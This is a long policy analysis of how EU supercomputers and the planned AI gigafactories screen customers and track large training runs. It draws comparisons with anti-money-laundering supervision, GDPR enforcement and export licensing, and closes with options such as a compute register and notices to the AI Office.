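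The systems should not diverge too much, because EuroHPC JU will base every framework contract on one model and the Commission has a seat on every governance body. The Commission could use what it learns at one site to question the operator of another. But the screening requirements do not require operators to share their refusals. If an operator turned a customer away without involving the governance body, the Commission might not hear of it, and the customer could apply to another site.

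A shared standard would also help the operators. A company that asks customers difficult questions may lose them to a less careful one, and all seven need to fill their machines to repay their investors. EuroHPC JU could remove this disadvantage by giving every site the same form.

### Does anyone check what a customer trains?

The screening requirements concern who the customer is and where it comes from. They set no compute threshold and do not require the operator to ask whether a customer will train a model, or to inform the AI Office about a large run. A German company could rent half of a gigafactory and train a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP without needing the governance body's approval.

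The German company would still have to notify the Commission under the AI Act. The tender also requires consortia to follow the Act, but the Act places no reporting duty on a company that only runs the machine. If the German company failed to notify the Commission, the operator could have all the evidence without being clearly instructed to pass it on.

Operators must provide extra physical and digital security for customers who run sensitive workloads, such as defence-related research or simulations of critical infrastructure, and they can do this only if customers describe their projects. An operator could add a question about large training runs to the same form with almost no extra work.

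The narrow scope of the screening makes sense given the EU's aim of keeping rival states out of a strategic facility and persuading European companies that their data is safe there. The tender leaves dangerous models from friendly developers to the AI Act. However, the governance body will already be monitoring users, and its Commission member could bring in colleagues from the AI Office, though the regulation does not require this.

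### Can an operator screen someone else's customers?

A gigafactory may sell much of its capacity to a few anchor customers, large buyers that give it a steady income. These may include hyperscalers (very large cloud companies), which will rent out the computing time to their own customers. The tender lets hyperscalers run their part of the site independently and exempts their services from its general sovereignty and data-residency terms. But it applies the screening duty to every end user, "irrespective of the commercial arrangements".

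Suppose an American cloud company rents 30,000 of a gigafactory's 100,000 accelerators. A Canadian software firm then rents 8,000 of them from the cloud company and trains a model. The operator sees one customer whose accelerators are busy. It has no contract with the Canadian firm and may not know its name, yet it is responsible for screening the firm.

The operator could use its contract with the cloud company to demand the names of all end users. But the gigafactory sells cloud services too, so the cloud company would be giving its customer list to a competitor. Cloud companies also move work between data centres, so the list could change from hour to hour.

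It would be more practical for the cloud company to screen its own customers under the gigafactory's rules and for an independent auditor to check the results. The auditor could confirm that the cloud company had identified the Canadian firm without showing the operator the rest of the customer list. This would work only if the cloud company agreed to store the necessary records where the auditor could inspect them, even though it is exempt from the data-residency terms.

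The phrase "final end-users" also needs a limit. If the Canadian firm runs a chatbot on the rented machines, a literal reading would include everyone who uses it, and nobody could usefully screen millions of people. A size threshold, like the one in Egan and Heim's scheme, would restrict the checks to customers who rent enough accelerators to train a large model.

Stopping a run would be harder than finding it. The operator could disconnect the cloud company's entire block but might not be able to stop only the Canadian firm's job. Disconnecting the block would interrupt many other customers' jobs and anger a company that pays for 30% of the site. The operator would need a contract clause requiring the cloud company to end a particular customer's job on request.

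How often this matters depends on who buys the computing time. Open Future expects that the companies with enough demand to make the sites viable will include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites the Commission's finding that operators of new data centres often lease them to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return. The tender requires bidders with a few large customers to plan for a broader base, but building one could take years.

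### One gigafactory in several countries

A consortium may spread a gigafactory across several member states if at least one site reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2. Fast fibre must link the sites, and the consortium must run them as a single technical system.

This gives small states a way to take part. In one of EuroHPC JU's examples, a large gigafactory starts with 40,000 accelerators in one country and 10,000 in another. The EU divides its €200 million in proportion, so the smaller site receives €40 million. Its host country would normally have to find at least as much, and in return would get a site with more than twice LUMI's capacity.

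Each host is "severally" responsible to the EU for the money it receives, meaning that it answers only for its own share. If the smaller site failed, the EU could seek the €40 million from its host but not, on this basis, from the larger site's host. The consortium agreement also divides the technical and regulatory duties among the hosts.

The tender is stricter about the contract as a whole. Companies that bid together are jointly liable for carrying it out, so EuroHPC JU could hold any of them responsible for poor screening at the smaller site. EuroHPC JU would prefer bidders to set up a single new company, which would itself be liable. Its owners' liability would depend on the guarantees they had given.

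The total compute used in a training run should be easier to work out when the run is split between two countries' sites of one gigafactory than between two EuroHPC supercomputers. One consortium runs both gigafactory sites, so it can combine the hours without asking a foreign centre for its records. Each host country has a seat on the same governance body, which could request the total. The remaining difficulty is that national law fills the gaps in EU law, as it does under today's hosting agreements, so the two countries may have different rules on matters such as when an operator may hand over customer records.

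### Keeping data in Europe and letting inspectors see it

Operators must store and process a gigafactory's operational data, including logs and metadata, only in the EU. EuroHPC JU wants to keep this data out of reach of ineligible third countries in law and in practice, even if a foreign court or security agency demands it. A carmaker or hospital that trains a model on confidential data has good reason to want this protection.

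The same rule could obstruct an international agreement on AI. If countries promised to report or limit very large training runs, each would want to check that the others did so. The most useful evidence would be accelerator hours, power readings and network traffic. Because these are all operational data, a foreign inspector could not simply take a copy home.

The tender aims to prevent unauthorised access, so the EU could still authorise inspections by treaty. Foreign inspectors could examine the logs inside the EU and leave without copies. Or an EU body could inspect the site and report only its conclusion, for example that no customer had used more than an agreed amount of compute. This would protect customers better, but other governments would have to trust the EU's inspectors. European governments might not accept the same offer from China or the United States.

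The exemption for anchor customers could allow American authorities to learn more than the European Commission about training runs on the part of a gigafactory occupied by an American cloud company. The company may keep its customer records in the United States, where American authorities could demand them. The gigafactory's logs in Europe would show how many accelerators the company occupied, but perhaps not who used them.

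### Are a few large sites easier to oversee?

Concentrating compute in gigafactories could make oversight easier. An overseer that dealt with only the seven gigafactory operators would cover more than 90% of the combined capacity of their sites and the nine EuroHPC machines. Covering the nine machines alone would mean dealing with at least 19 allocators. Gigafactory operators will also know how many hours each customer used, because they have to bill accurately.

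Gigafactory operators will probably have more staff and experience than a small public centre. EuroHPC JU requires bidders to have averaged more than €200 million in yearly turnover over three years and to have operated a data centre of at least 5 MW. Such a company can afford a compliance department, whereas a centre like Vega's relies on a support team that also answers users' technical questions. EuroHPC JU can also withhold funding, since the second phase depends partly on whether the consortium has met its obligations.

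Gigafactories, however, will have less incentive than public centres to refuse doubtful projects. A gigafactory has billions to repay and loses income when it refuses a customer, especially in its first years, whereas a public centre loses nothing because other researchers are waiting for computing time. The gigafactory's operators will also know less about what customers plan to do, because no panel of scientists reviews commercial orders.

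Large runs will also be harder to spot. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up all of JUPITER for 12 days, and hundreds of other users would notice. At a large gigafactory, the same run could use a tenth of the machine for a month and look like an ordinary order from a mid-sized customer. To detect it, the operator would have to add up each customer's compute and compare the total with a threshold.

The gigafactories will not replace the smaller sites. The EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories will keep their own allocators, and a developer could combine a public grant with commercial time. The tender calls for bidders to plan software that works with the EuroHPC Federation Platform. If the operators also entered their public allocations there, EuroHPC could see those hours alongside its other grants, but it would not see the commercial hours.

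On balance, concentration makes it much easier to collect the figures, if someone has the right to ask for them. The tender gives the governance body a right to monitor types of users, but not a right to each customer's compute total. Bidders accept the terms of the model contract when they submit a tender, so EuroHPC JU may find it difficult to add such a right before the first contracts are signed. It will have another opportunity in the Phase 2 contracts, when the consortia want up to €800 million more from the EU.

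## Are small states weaker supervisors?

The record does not clearly show that small states supervise worse than large ones. Authorities in Estonia, Latvia and Malta missed serious money laundering at banks, but large banks in Germany, France and the Netherlands had similar failures. The small EU states have been quicker than the large ones to appoint national authorities for AI. The American and British programmes for public AI computing check their users in much the same way as EuroHPC.

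### The argument against small states

A small state may have only a handful of people who understand both AI and supercomputers, so it has to check fewer projects or check them less carefully. It may also be lenient with users to attract them. And if someone trains a dangerous model on its machine, most of the people harmed will probably live elsewhere.

This last point can be written as a condition. A state that considers only its own interests will pay for a check if

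cost of the check < its share of the harm × total harm the check should prevent

Suppose a check costs €200,000 a year and should prevent €10 million of harm, spread evenly over the EU's 450 million people. Germany, with about 19% of them, avoids €1.9 million of harm, so the check is worth paying for. Slovenia, with 2.1 million people, avoids about €47,000 and would skip it.

If the same harm were spread over the whole world, Germany's share would be only about €100,000, so Germany would skip the check too. The argument therefore applies to every European state when the danger is worldwide. It also leaves out harm that only the host would suffer, such as sanctions or a damaged reputation, which the banking cases suggest can be large.

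### Estonia, Latvia and Malta

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, so the closest precedent is anti-money-laundering supervision. EU directives set common duties for banks, and national supervisors enforced them.

In 2018 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, admitted that €200 billion of suspicious transactions had passed through its Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015 (Gronholt-Pedersen, Reuters, 2019). That was about ten times Estonia's annual economic output at the time. The Estonian authority supervised the branch's controls against money laundering, and the Danish authority supervised the bank as a whole. Each later blamed the other in public. EuroHPC machines have a similar division of work, so a centre and EuroHPC may each assume that the other is checking users.

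The Latvian bank ABLV served many customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries. In February 2018, the US Treasury accused it of making money laundering part of its business and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Customers withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank (ECB) declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail. The ECB already supervised the bank's financial soundness, but EU law left supervision against money laundering to the Latvian authority.

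Malta's financial intelligence unit inspected Pilatus Bank in 2016, found serious shortcomings and closed the case without a penalty. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that sets standards for national supervisors, concluded in July 2018 that the unit had broken EU law. The European Central Bank withdrew the bank's licence later that year.

Latvia best fits the idea that states compete by being lenient. In the mid-2010s foreigners held about half of all deposits in its banks, so a strict supervisor would have threatened a national industry. But the collapse of ABLV, a Latvian bank, shows how much a host can lose when a foreign government steps in.

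There is also good evidence that small states are short of specialists. In 2019 Finland's financial supervisor was doubling its anti-money-laundering staff to ten, according to FIN-FSA's *Report on anti money laundering and its implementation in Europe* (2019). That implies it had about five when Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, moved its headquarters to Helsinki the year before. Even in a well-run country like Finland, one large company can suddenly change a small supervisor's workload, and a new supercomputer could do the same.

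### Failures in larger states

The European Commission's *Assessment of recent alleged money laundering cases involving EU credit institutions* (2019) examined ten banks. Six of the cases arose in small states: Danske's branch and Versobank in Estonia, ABLV in Latvia, Pilatus and Satabank in Malta, and FBME in Cyprus. The other four banks were Deutsche Bank, ING, Nordea and Société Générale.

Small states account for six of the ten cases but only a very small share of Europe's banking. However, the Commission chose cases that were already public and warned against concluding that other banks and authorities had no problems, so the sample can't show how often supervisors fail. It may also make small states look worse, because their failures ended more dramatically. Five of the six small-state cases led to the closure of a bank or branch, and the sixth led to restrictions. The four larger banks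 paid fines or settled, and stayed open.

The banks' weaknesses were typical of understaffed offices. One bank limited the number of alerts from its monitoring software to what its staff could handle. Another had impressive written policies but major gaps in practice. Many struggled to find out who really owned their customers. A supercomputing centre with two people to review suspicious jobs might also be tempted to adjust its software to flag only as many jobs as they could handle.

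According to Mondaq's *European Commission publishes post mortem report on recent money laundering cases*, the review found significant shortcomings in enforcement by national authorities too.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021) puts more weight on how the authorities worked together. National supervisors used different scales to score a bank's risk, so the ECB could not easily compare their assessments. An agreement to exchange information took effect in January 2019, but for the next eleven months the ECB received nothing from national supervisors as part of its regular annual cycle. Over the following seven months it received 152 sets of information about 110 banks. Some of the ECB's own messages to national supervisors took up to six months, largely because several layers of managers had to approve them.

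### When supervisors judge one another

Members of a shared board might press a weak colleague to supervise properly, since they all suffer if one of them lets criminals in. The Danske case tested this, because the EBA's Board of Supervisors consists mainly of national supervisors. In February 2019 the EBA began to investigate whether the Danish and Estonian authorities had broken EU law, and a panel proposed finding that both had done so several times between 2007 and 2014.

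The board voted the proposal down, and the EBA (2019) closed the investigation the next day. In a letter to the Commission, the EBA described the rejection as conclusive. The voting record became public two years later, and Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* reports that both authorities under investigation had voted against the finding.

The Danish FSA (2019), Denmark's financial supervisor, interprets the vote by the European Banking Authority's (EBA) board as a decision that the FSA had not broken EU law, based partly on the FSA's written response. The board may have had sound legal reasons. But the European Court of Auditors found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members in a case that matches this one, though the Court does not name the countries. The European Commission had no vote on the board, and the EBA refused to show the Commission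 the draft before the meeting.

The auditors examined four money-laundering cases that the Commission had referred to the EBA. The EBA declined to investigate two, but took 13 months to say so in one case and 26 in the other. It investigated the remaining two and found a breach in one. The Commission usually made its request within days of a media report, so journalists had often noticed the problem before the supervisors' colleagues acted.

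EuroHPC's Governing Board also includes the states whose work it would have to criticise. The Commission has a vote there, which helps, but a country that complains about another's access procedure knows that its own may be criticised next.

### Why the EU created AMLA

The EU responded with a central Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), based in Frankfurt. The Commission proposed it in 2021, the law passed in 2024, and AMLA began work in July 2025.

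In 2027 AMLA will choose forty of the EU's most significant financial institutions, which it will supervise directly from 2028, according to FIAU Malta's *AMLA publishes its Single Programming Document for 2026*. It will be able to inspect these institutions, give them binding orders and fine them. National authorities will keep supervising all other firms. Freshfields' *Unveiling AMLA's blueprint* explains that AMLA will set common standards for them, monitor whether they comply and offer training. In exceptional cases AMLA can ask the Commission to let it take over supervision of a firm that a national supervisor has failed to deal with.

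At the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), an executive board of a chair and five full-time members will make decisions about individual institutions. The board members do not represent national supervisors, so AMLA avoids the main weakness of the European Banking Authority's vote.

The change has been slow and expensive. Direct supervision will begin ten years after ABLV collapsed, and AMLA (2026) expects to grow from 120 staff at the end of 2025 to 432 two years later. It will still depend on national authorities for information. In May 2026 AMLA sent them a standard template for collecting data on the firms it might supervise, with a deadline of 15 August (Regulation Tomorrow, *AMLA issues reporting package for the identification of provisionally eligible obliged entities*, 2026). A small national authority that sends poor data could therefore weaken AMLA's supervision.

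### Data protection and export licences

Data protection gives a more encouraging example of peer pressure. National authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but they must cooperate on cross-border cases. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts this system with the AI Act's division of work between Brussels and the member states.

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads the case. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so the regulator of a country of about five million people leads many of Europe's biggest cases. Critics have long accused it of being slow and lenient. In a case against WhatsApp, it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine in 2021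 was €225 million. Two years later, the board required Ireland to fine Meta in a case where the Irish draft had proposed no fine, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

The data protection board was judging a company's conduct, while the banking supervisors were judging a colleague's. The board's members also had their own citizens to protect, and their decision was binding on Ireland. If EuroHPC wanted its members to correct one another, letting them object to a particular project would probably work better than asking them to condemn a particular country.

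A small regulator can also be tough. In 2021 Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000 people, fined Amazon €746 million, the largest GDPR fine at the time. Amazon challenged it in court.

Export licensing deals more directly with applicants who try one authority after another. EU countries share a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and national authorities license their export. When one authority refuses a licence, it notifies the others. Another authority that receives an essentially identical request must consult the one that refused. It can still grant the licence, but it must explain why. EuroHPC's allocators have no comparable duty to notify or consult each other.

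This system also places much responsibility on some fairly small countries. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, licenses exports of the lithography machines that the world's most advanced chip factories depend on. Its officials deal with these machines regularly because the manufacturer, ASML, is Dutch. Luxembourg and Slovenia could similarly build expertise in supercomputing, but they would have to hire people for it.

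### Who profits from a bad customer?

The comparison with banking is weakest on financial incentives. A bank earned more if it asked foreign customers fewer questions. Danske estimated its gross income from the foreign customers of its Estonian branch at 1.5 billion Danish kroner (about €200 million) over nine years.

At the $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, Slovenia's Vega would earn about $1.3 million a year if it sold all its GPU time. It gives most of that time away and has other applicants waiting, so leniency toward a user would earn it very little.

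Centres have other reasons to be accommodating. An AI factory needs successful start-ups to justify its public funding, and a new factory in a small country may worry about having too few users. Its manager might not want to put applicants off with questions about their owners. Because access is free, centres also lack the customer income that banks use to pay for compliance staff.

The analogy with banks applies again to the AI gigafactories. A secondary site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could earn about $175 million a year if it sold all its computing time at the same price. That is more than a hundred times Vega's hypothetical income, and enough for a small host state to care about keeping customers happy.

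### Which states have named their AI authorities?

The AI Act required every member state to name two kinds of national authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market, and a notifying authority approves the bodies that test certain high-risk systems beforehand. According to a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, nine states had named both kinds by 17 June 2026, 12 had made partial progress, and six had named none.

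The table divides the institute's results by population.

| Member states | Both named | Partial progress | None named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 states with about six million people or fewer | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 larger states | 2 | 9 | 4 |

The seven small states that had finished were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Italy and Hungary were the only larger states that had finished. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were still waiting for legislation or for one of the two appointments. Among the hosts of the nine EuroHPC machines compared earlier, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had named both authorities and Bulgaria had named neither.

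The official list differs but points to the same conclusion. Marcelin counted eight contact authorities on it in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* shows that six of the eight were in small states: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Slovenia. Decisions in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still pending.

The sources disagree about some countries, including Denmark. The institute counts Denmark as finished because a 2025 law named the authorities. But the Commission's list had no entry for Denmark, and the Danish newspaper article *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported in August that the country had still not appointed its supervisor. Even if Denmark is counted differently, the small states remain well ahead.

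Small governments may find it easier to decide who should supervise. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. In Austria, a country of nine million, the opposition Green party blamed a year of delay on arguments over who should be responsible (Grüne, 2026). But a simple structure can't be the whole explanation, because Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies and still finished early.

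The institute's table covers only the appointment of authorities, and staffing an authority is much harder than naming one. Even a full staff might not help with large training runs, because only the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described suggests that specialists are also scarce outside small states.

In an open letter, three organisations and their supporters urged the EU itself to build the capacity to verify what AI companies declare, including how much compute they use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Member states can at least share what they learn through the European AI Board, an advisory body with one representative per country. They discussed their experience of market surveillance at its meeting on 18 November 2026.

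### How Washington divided the EU

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. It sorted countries into three tiers and split the EU between the top two. Ten member states were in the top tier, with almost unrestricted access: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were in the middle tier.

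The rule generally capped a middle-tier country's imports from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Smaller orders did not count towards the cap, and approved companies could import more. Without an approved company, a country like Portugal or Poland could not have filled a gigafactory with 75,000 H100-equivalents.

The hosts of the four large EuroHPC machines (Germany, Finland, Spain and Italy) were all in the top tier, while the hosts of the five small ones (Luxembourg, Czechia, Slovenia, Portugal and Bulgaria) were all in the middle tier. At first sight, the US government seems to have judged small hosts less reliable.

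Yet size explains the division poorly. Denmark, Finland and Ireland were in the top tier, while Poland, with more than 36 million people, was not. Of the states that joined the EU from 1995 onwards, only Finland and Sweden made the top tier. The Americans presented the top tier as a group of close allies that protected advanced technology well, but published no comparison of the member states' supervisors. The rule is better evidence of how outsiders treated these countries than of how well the countries checked their users.

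The rule never applied in practice. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 focuses far more on a data centre's customers than on its host country. Still, a host's chip supply could again be at risk if the US government distrusted its checks, so even a small state has a selfish reason to check carefully.

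### Are American and British checks stricter?

If small size caused the gaps in EuroHPC's checks, programmes run by one large state should not have the same gaps.

The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers at American institutions access to machines that universities, government laboratories and companies already operate. Applicants describe their project and the resources they need, and reviewers judge the quality of the plan and whether it suits the machine. EuroHPC's application process is similar, and its machines are also spread among separate operators, but NAIRR's operators are all in one country.

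Identity checks in NAIRR depend on who owns the machine. US Department of Energy laboratories, some of which contributed computers to the pilot, review foreign citizens before giving them accounts. University centres rely more on a researcher's affiliation. The laboratories are stricter because they also handle sensitive government research, and a laboratory in a small country could apply the same rule.

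The task force that designed NAIRR recommended in 2023 that NAIRR's operator review proposals for risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Such a review goes beyond the criteria on EuroHPC's AI for Science page, but it might not catch a team training a model with dangerous abilities.

The British counterpart is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 accelerators of the same type as JUPITER's. A developer using the whole machine could reach the AI Act's threshold in about 53 days. Researchers log in through MyAccessID, as they do for LUMI, so British universities vouch for their staff as Finnish ones do. The public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, expects universities to examine their foreign partners, which again leaves much of the checking to the user's employer.

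The British government promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to these computers. A country that concentrates its public compute can thus give safety researchers ready access to it. But priority access does not give the institute the job of checking other users.

In both countries, the main questions are whether applicants belong to an eligible institution and whether their project deserves the computing time. Neither programme focuses on tracing a company's owners or reporting runs above a compute threshold. These gaps seem to come from the traditions of academic computing, which EuroHPC shares, rather than from the size of the host state.

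### What many reviewers can and cannot do

Having several allocators could improve oversight, since an applicant who deceives one may not deceive another. But this helps only if the project needs approval from more than one.

Suppose each allocator wrongly approves a certain harmful project 10% of the time, and each decides independently. If the project needs two approvals, it gets through 1% of the time. If one approval is enough and the applicant can try three allocators, the chance of success is

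1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

With twelve allocators, the chance that at least one approves would be about 72%. Few applicants could apply to all twelve of LUMI's allocators, because national allocators mostly serve researchers in their own country, but a consortium with partners in three countries could more easily apply to three. Today one approval is usually enough to use the machine, so adding allocators helps a persistent applicant more than it helps an overseer. If the allocators consulted one another after a refusal, as export authorities do, the extra reviewers would become an advantage for oversight.

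Dispersion also limits the damage if a company or a politician gains control of one allocator. A minister who wanted to favour a developer could put pressure on the agency running a single national programme, but in EuroHPC would control only a national share. If Slovenia's allocator gave a developer its entire 65% of Vega, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would still take about 16 years. The national half of JUPITER could finish it in 24 days, so the most dangerous allocator to capture is in the EU's largest state. But if a small state bought a new machine with 1,400 Nvidia B200 chips, a developer given half of its time could complete the run in about six months.

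## What would a shared oversight scheme look like, and what would it cost?

A shared scheme could range from two extra questions on an application form to an international treaty. EuroHPC's Governing Board could adopt most of the lighter measures alone, but only for Union access time. Applying them to existing national time would require each country's consent or a new EU law. If EuroHPC notified the AI Office of every grant large enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would send about three to thirty notices a year, judging by published awards.

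### Six options and who could adopt them

The table runs from the lightest option to the heaviest.

| Option | Gap it would close | What the Governing Board could do alone | What needs the states or new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum user checks in the EuroHPC Access Policy | Unknown owners and undeclared grants elsewhere | Everything, for Union time | Nothing |
| The same checks for national time, the infrastructure seal and EU money | Applicants who try another allocator | Terms for new hosts and for hours that states hand over | Existing national time and the seal |
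| A register of projects and cumulative FLOP | Runs split between machines | Entries for Union grants | Entries for national grants and commercial customers |
| Automatic notice to the AI Office | Large runs that a developer fails to report | Notices about Union grants | Notices about all other computing time |
| A power to suspend a job at every site | Runs that continue elsewhere after one centre stops them | Withdrawal of Union grants | Orders covering national and commercial jobs |
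| An international scheme | Runs that move outside Europe | Preparation of records | A treaty |

### Minimum checks on users

The Governing Board decides who has access rights to the Union's share of each machine (EuroHPC JU, 2021). It could therefore require every applicant to name its ultimate owners and list any other computing time it holds or has requested for the same model. These questions would address the ownership gap and give reviewers a first hint of a split run. They would also be easy to add because applicants to the AI factories already enter all their information in one online form, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*.

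An applicant could lie, and EuroHPC would not have the staff to investigate everyone. It could automatically check owners against sanctions lists and examine a sample of applications by hand. A false answer would at least give EuroHPC a clear reason to end the grant.

The Council of the European Union has set how the Board votes on the conditions for using the Union's computing time at the gigafactories. A decision needs the support of the Commission and at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of their population. The 12 states with about six million people or fewer could not block a common standard even together, but the Commission could block one alone.

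### Extending the checks to national time

National time is harder because the Board does not set its conditions. For new machines, EuroHPC can write common checks into the hosting agreement before it commits money. Existing hosts would have to agree to an amendment, and each country would have to change its own procedure.

The gigafactory rules offer another way to introduce shared oversight. Every country that supports a gigafactory must sign an administrative agreement with EuroHPC, and the Council of the European Union requires this agreement to cover reporting and audits as well as the country's access time. EuroHPC could ask for common user checks in the same agreement. It would need careful wording, because a country could argue that the audits concern only its payments.

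The infrastructure seal gives EuroHPC less leverage. A national facility that is fast enough has a right to the seal on request, so the Board could hardly add a condition about user checks. The Council would have to amend the regulation, which it can do by qualified majority. However, hours that a state voluntarily gives to EuroHPC become Union time and fall under the Board's conditions.

State aid rules may provide the most practical incentive. *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a study of Poland's two AI factories by the think tank Interface, found that Poland could not yet give companies free time on the national half of the machines. EU rules restrict subsidies that distort competition, and the exemption for EuroHPC's half does not cover Poland's. Interface proposes an EU template for national schemes, covering eligible activities and procedures for audit and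 verification. If the Commission added the ownership questions to that template, countries would have a reason to adopt them, because the template would also help them open their machines to start-ups.

Norway, Switzerland and Iceland allocate time on LUMI but are outside the EU. A new EU regulation would not bind their allocators directly, so Finland and its partners would also have to change their consortium agreement.

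### One register for all grants

A register would record each project, the organisations behind it, the machine, the type of chip, and the hours granted and used. It would convert the hours to FLOP and add them up. The EuroHPC Federation Platform could supply the entries for Union grants, and national allocators would have to send their own.

OpenEuroLLM shows why the type of chip matters. In December 2025 the project received 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, and AI Sweden (2025) called it the first AI project with strategic access to several EuroHPC machines at once. At 40% utilisation, 10 million hours would yield about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100-class chips but only 4.5 × 10²⁴ on Leonardo's A100s. Nobody can tell whether the grant is large enough for a training run above the AI Act's threshold without knowing how the hours are divided between the machines.

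The register would need a shared identifier for each model as well as one for each organisation, because a large university may have a hundred unrelated projects that together use more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A shared scheme would also need better data than EuroHPC's public list of awards, in which two entries are titled *EuroDistil-Compact*. One describes a compact European language model and a grant of 80,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5. The other lists 90,000 node-hours on JUPITER but describes software for mapping trees in western Germany. A program that matched entries by title would add the two grants and find 680,000 GPU-hours, or about 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, for what may be two unrelated projects.

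### Automatic notice to the AI Office

Under a notice rule, the register would alert the AI Office whenever a new grant took a project's total above a set level. The developer would still have to report under the AI Act, and the notice would help the AI Office spot a missing report before the run ended.

For the largest Union grants, this would mostly mean passing information from one part of the Commission to another. The Commission sits on the Governing Board, which approves Extreme Scale projects. According to a EuroHPC JU decision, it also gives an opinion on requests for strategic access before the Executive Director assesses them technically. Someone in the Commission therefore knows about such a project before it starts, but the staff who work on the AI Act may not.

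The Board could introduce notices for Union grants by telling applicants about them in the terms of each call. National allocators could join voluntarily. To make notices compulsory for every operator, including the commercial part of a gigafactory, Parliament and the Council would have to create a duty in the AI Act or another law.

### Stopping a job at every site

A single computing centre can already ban users who break its rules, as CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025) allows at a French centre. But a ban at one centre does not stop the same team from running jobs in Finland or Spain.

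The Board could make every Union grant conditional on a common suspension rule, so that EuroHPC could withdraw a project's Union time on all machines at once. The operators would have to cancel running jobs, because blocking a user's login doesn't stop them. To suspend national grants or commercial customers, EuroHPC would need either the allocators' consent or a law naming the authority that can order a suspension.

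A mistaken order to stop a run on 1,000 accelerators for three days would delay 72,000 GPU-hours of work, worth about $144,000 at $2 an hour. Much of this value would not be lost, since developers regularly save the model and the centre could lend the chips to someone else. But a team near the end of its grant might be unable to finish.

The power would need limits to prevent abuse. Sastry and colleagues discuss dividing control over the riskiest training runs among several parties, so that none can act alone. A simple European version could require both the AI Office and the machine's operator to agree to a suspension, which would end after three days unless a court or an independent panel extended it.

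### Joining an international scheme

Even a complete European register would not reveal a training run that had moved to another continent. Sastry and colleagues describe two measures with a wider reach. AI developers and cloud companies could regularly report large uses of training compute to governments, and an international registry could track advanced AI chips from the factory through every sale. The registry would therefore include the chips in all nine EuroHPC machines compared earlier.

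*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and combines such a registry with customer checks, production limits and hardware caps in a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". Most of its eleven mechanisms come from earlier work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper mentions two possible thresholds for closer scrutiny, both taken from regulatory proposals: a cluster speed of 10²⁰ operations per second and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. No current EuroHPC machine reaches that speed, but each of the four large ones could complete such a run within a year.

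MIRI researchers proposed much stricter limits in a November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to declare and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

| Proposal | Where it would apply | EuroHPC machines covered, out of nine |
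|---|---|---|
| International chip registry | Every advanced AI chip | 9 |
| Scrutiny of very fast clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 0 |
| Scrutiny of very large runs | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 that could finish within a year |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 9 |

The draft treaty would change what Europe's public centres do. Discoverer, the smallest machine in the comparison, has twice as many chips as the threshold for monitoring. A full Fast Lane grant on H100s could support a run that governments would have to monitor. The treaty would have banned training ALIA-40B and Apertus.

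The Governing Board could not join a treaty on the EU's behalf. The EU and possibly its member states would have to sign, while Norway, Switzerland and other non-EU members of EuroHPC would each decide whether to join. The Board could still prepare by having all hosts keep compatible records. If foreign inspectors did not trust the records alone, they would need physical evidence, such as the power measurements that Gargiulo and Kulp tested on a single chip.

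### How many projects would a notice at 10²⁴ FLOP catch?

A notice level of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, which leaves a margin to account for developers that hold several grants. At 40% utilisation, a project reaches it with about 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s, 1.8 million on LUMI's MI250X chips or 2.2 million on Leonardo's A100s.

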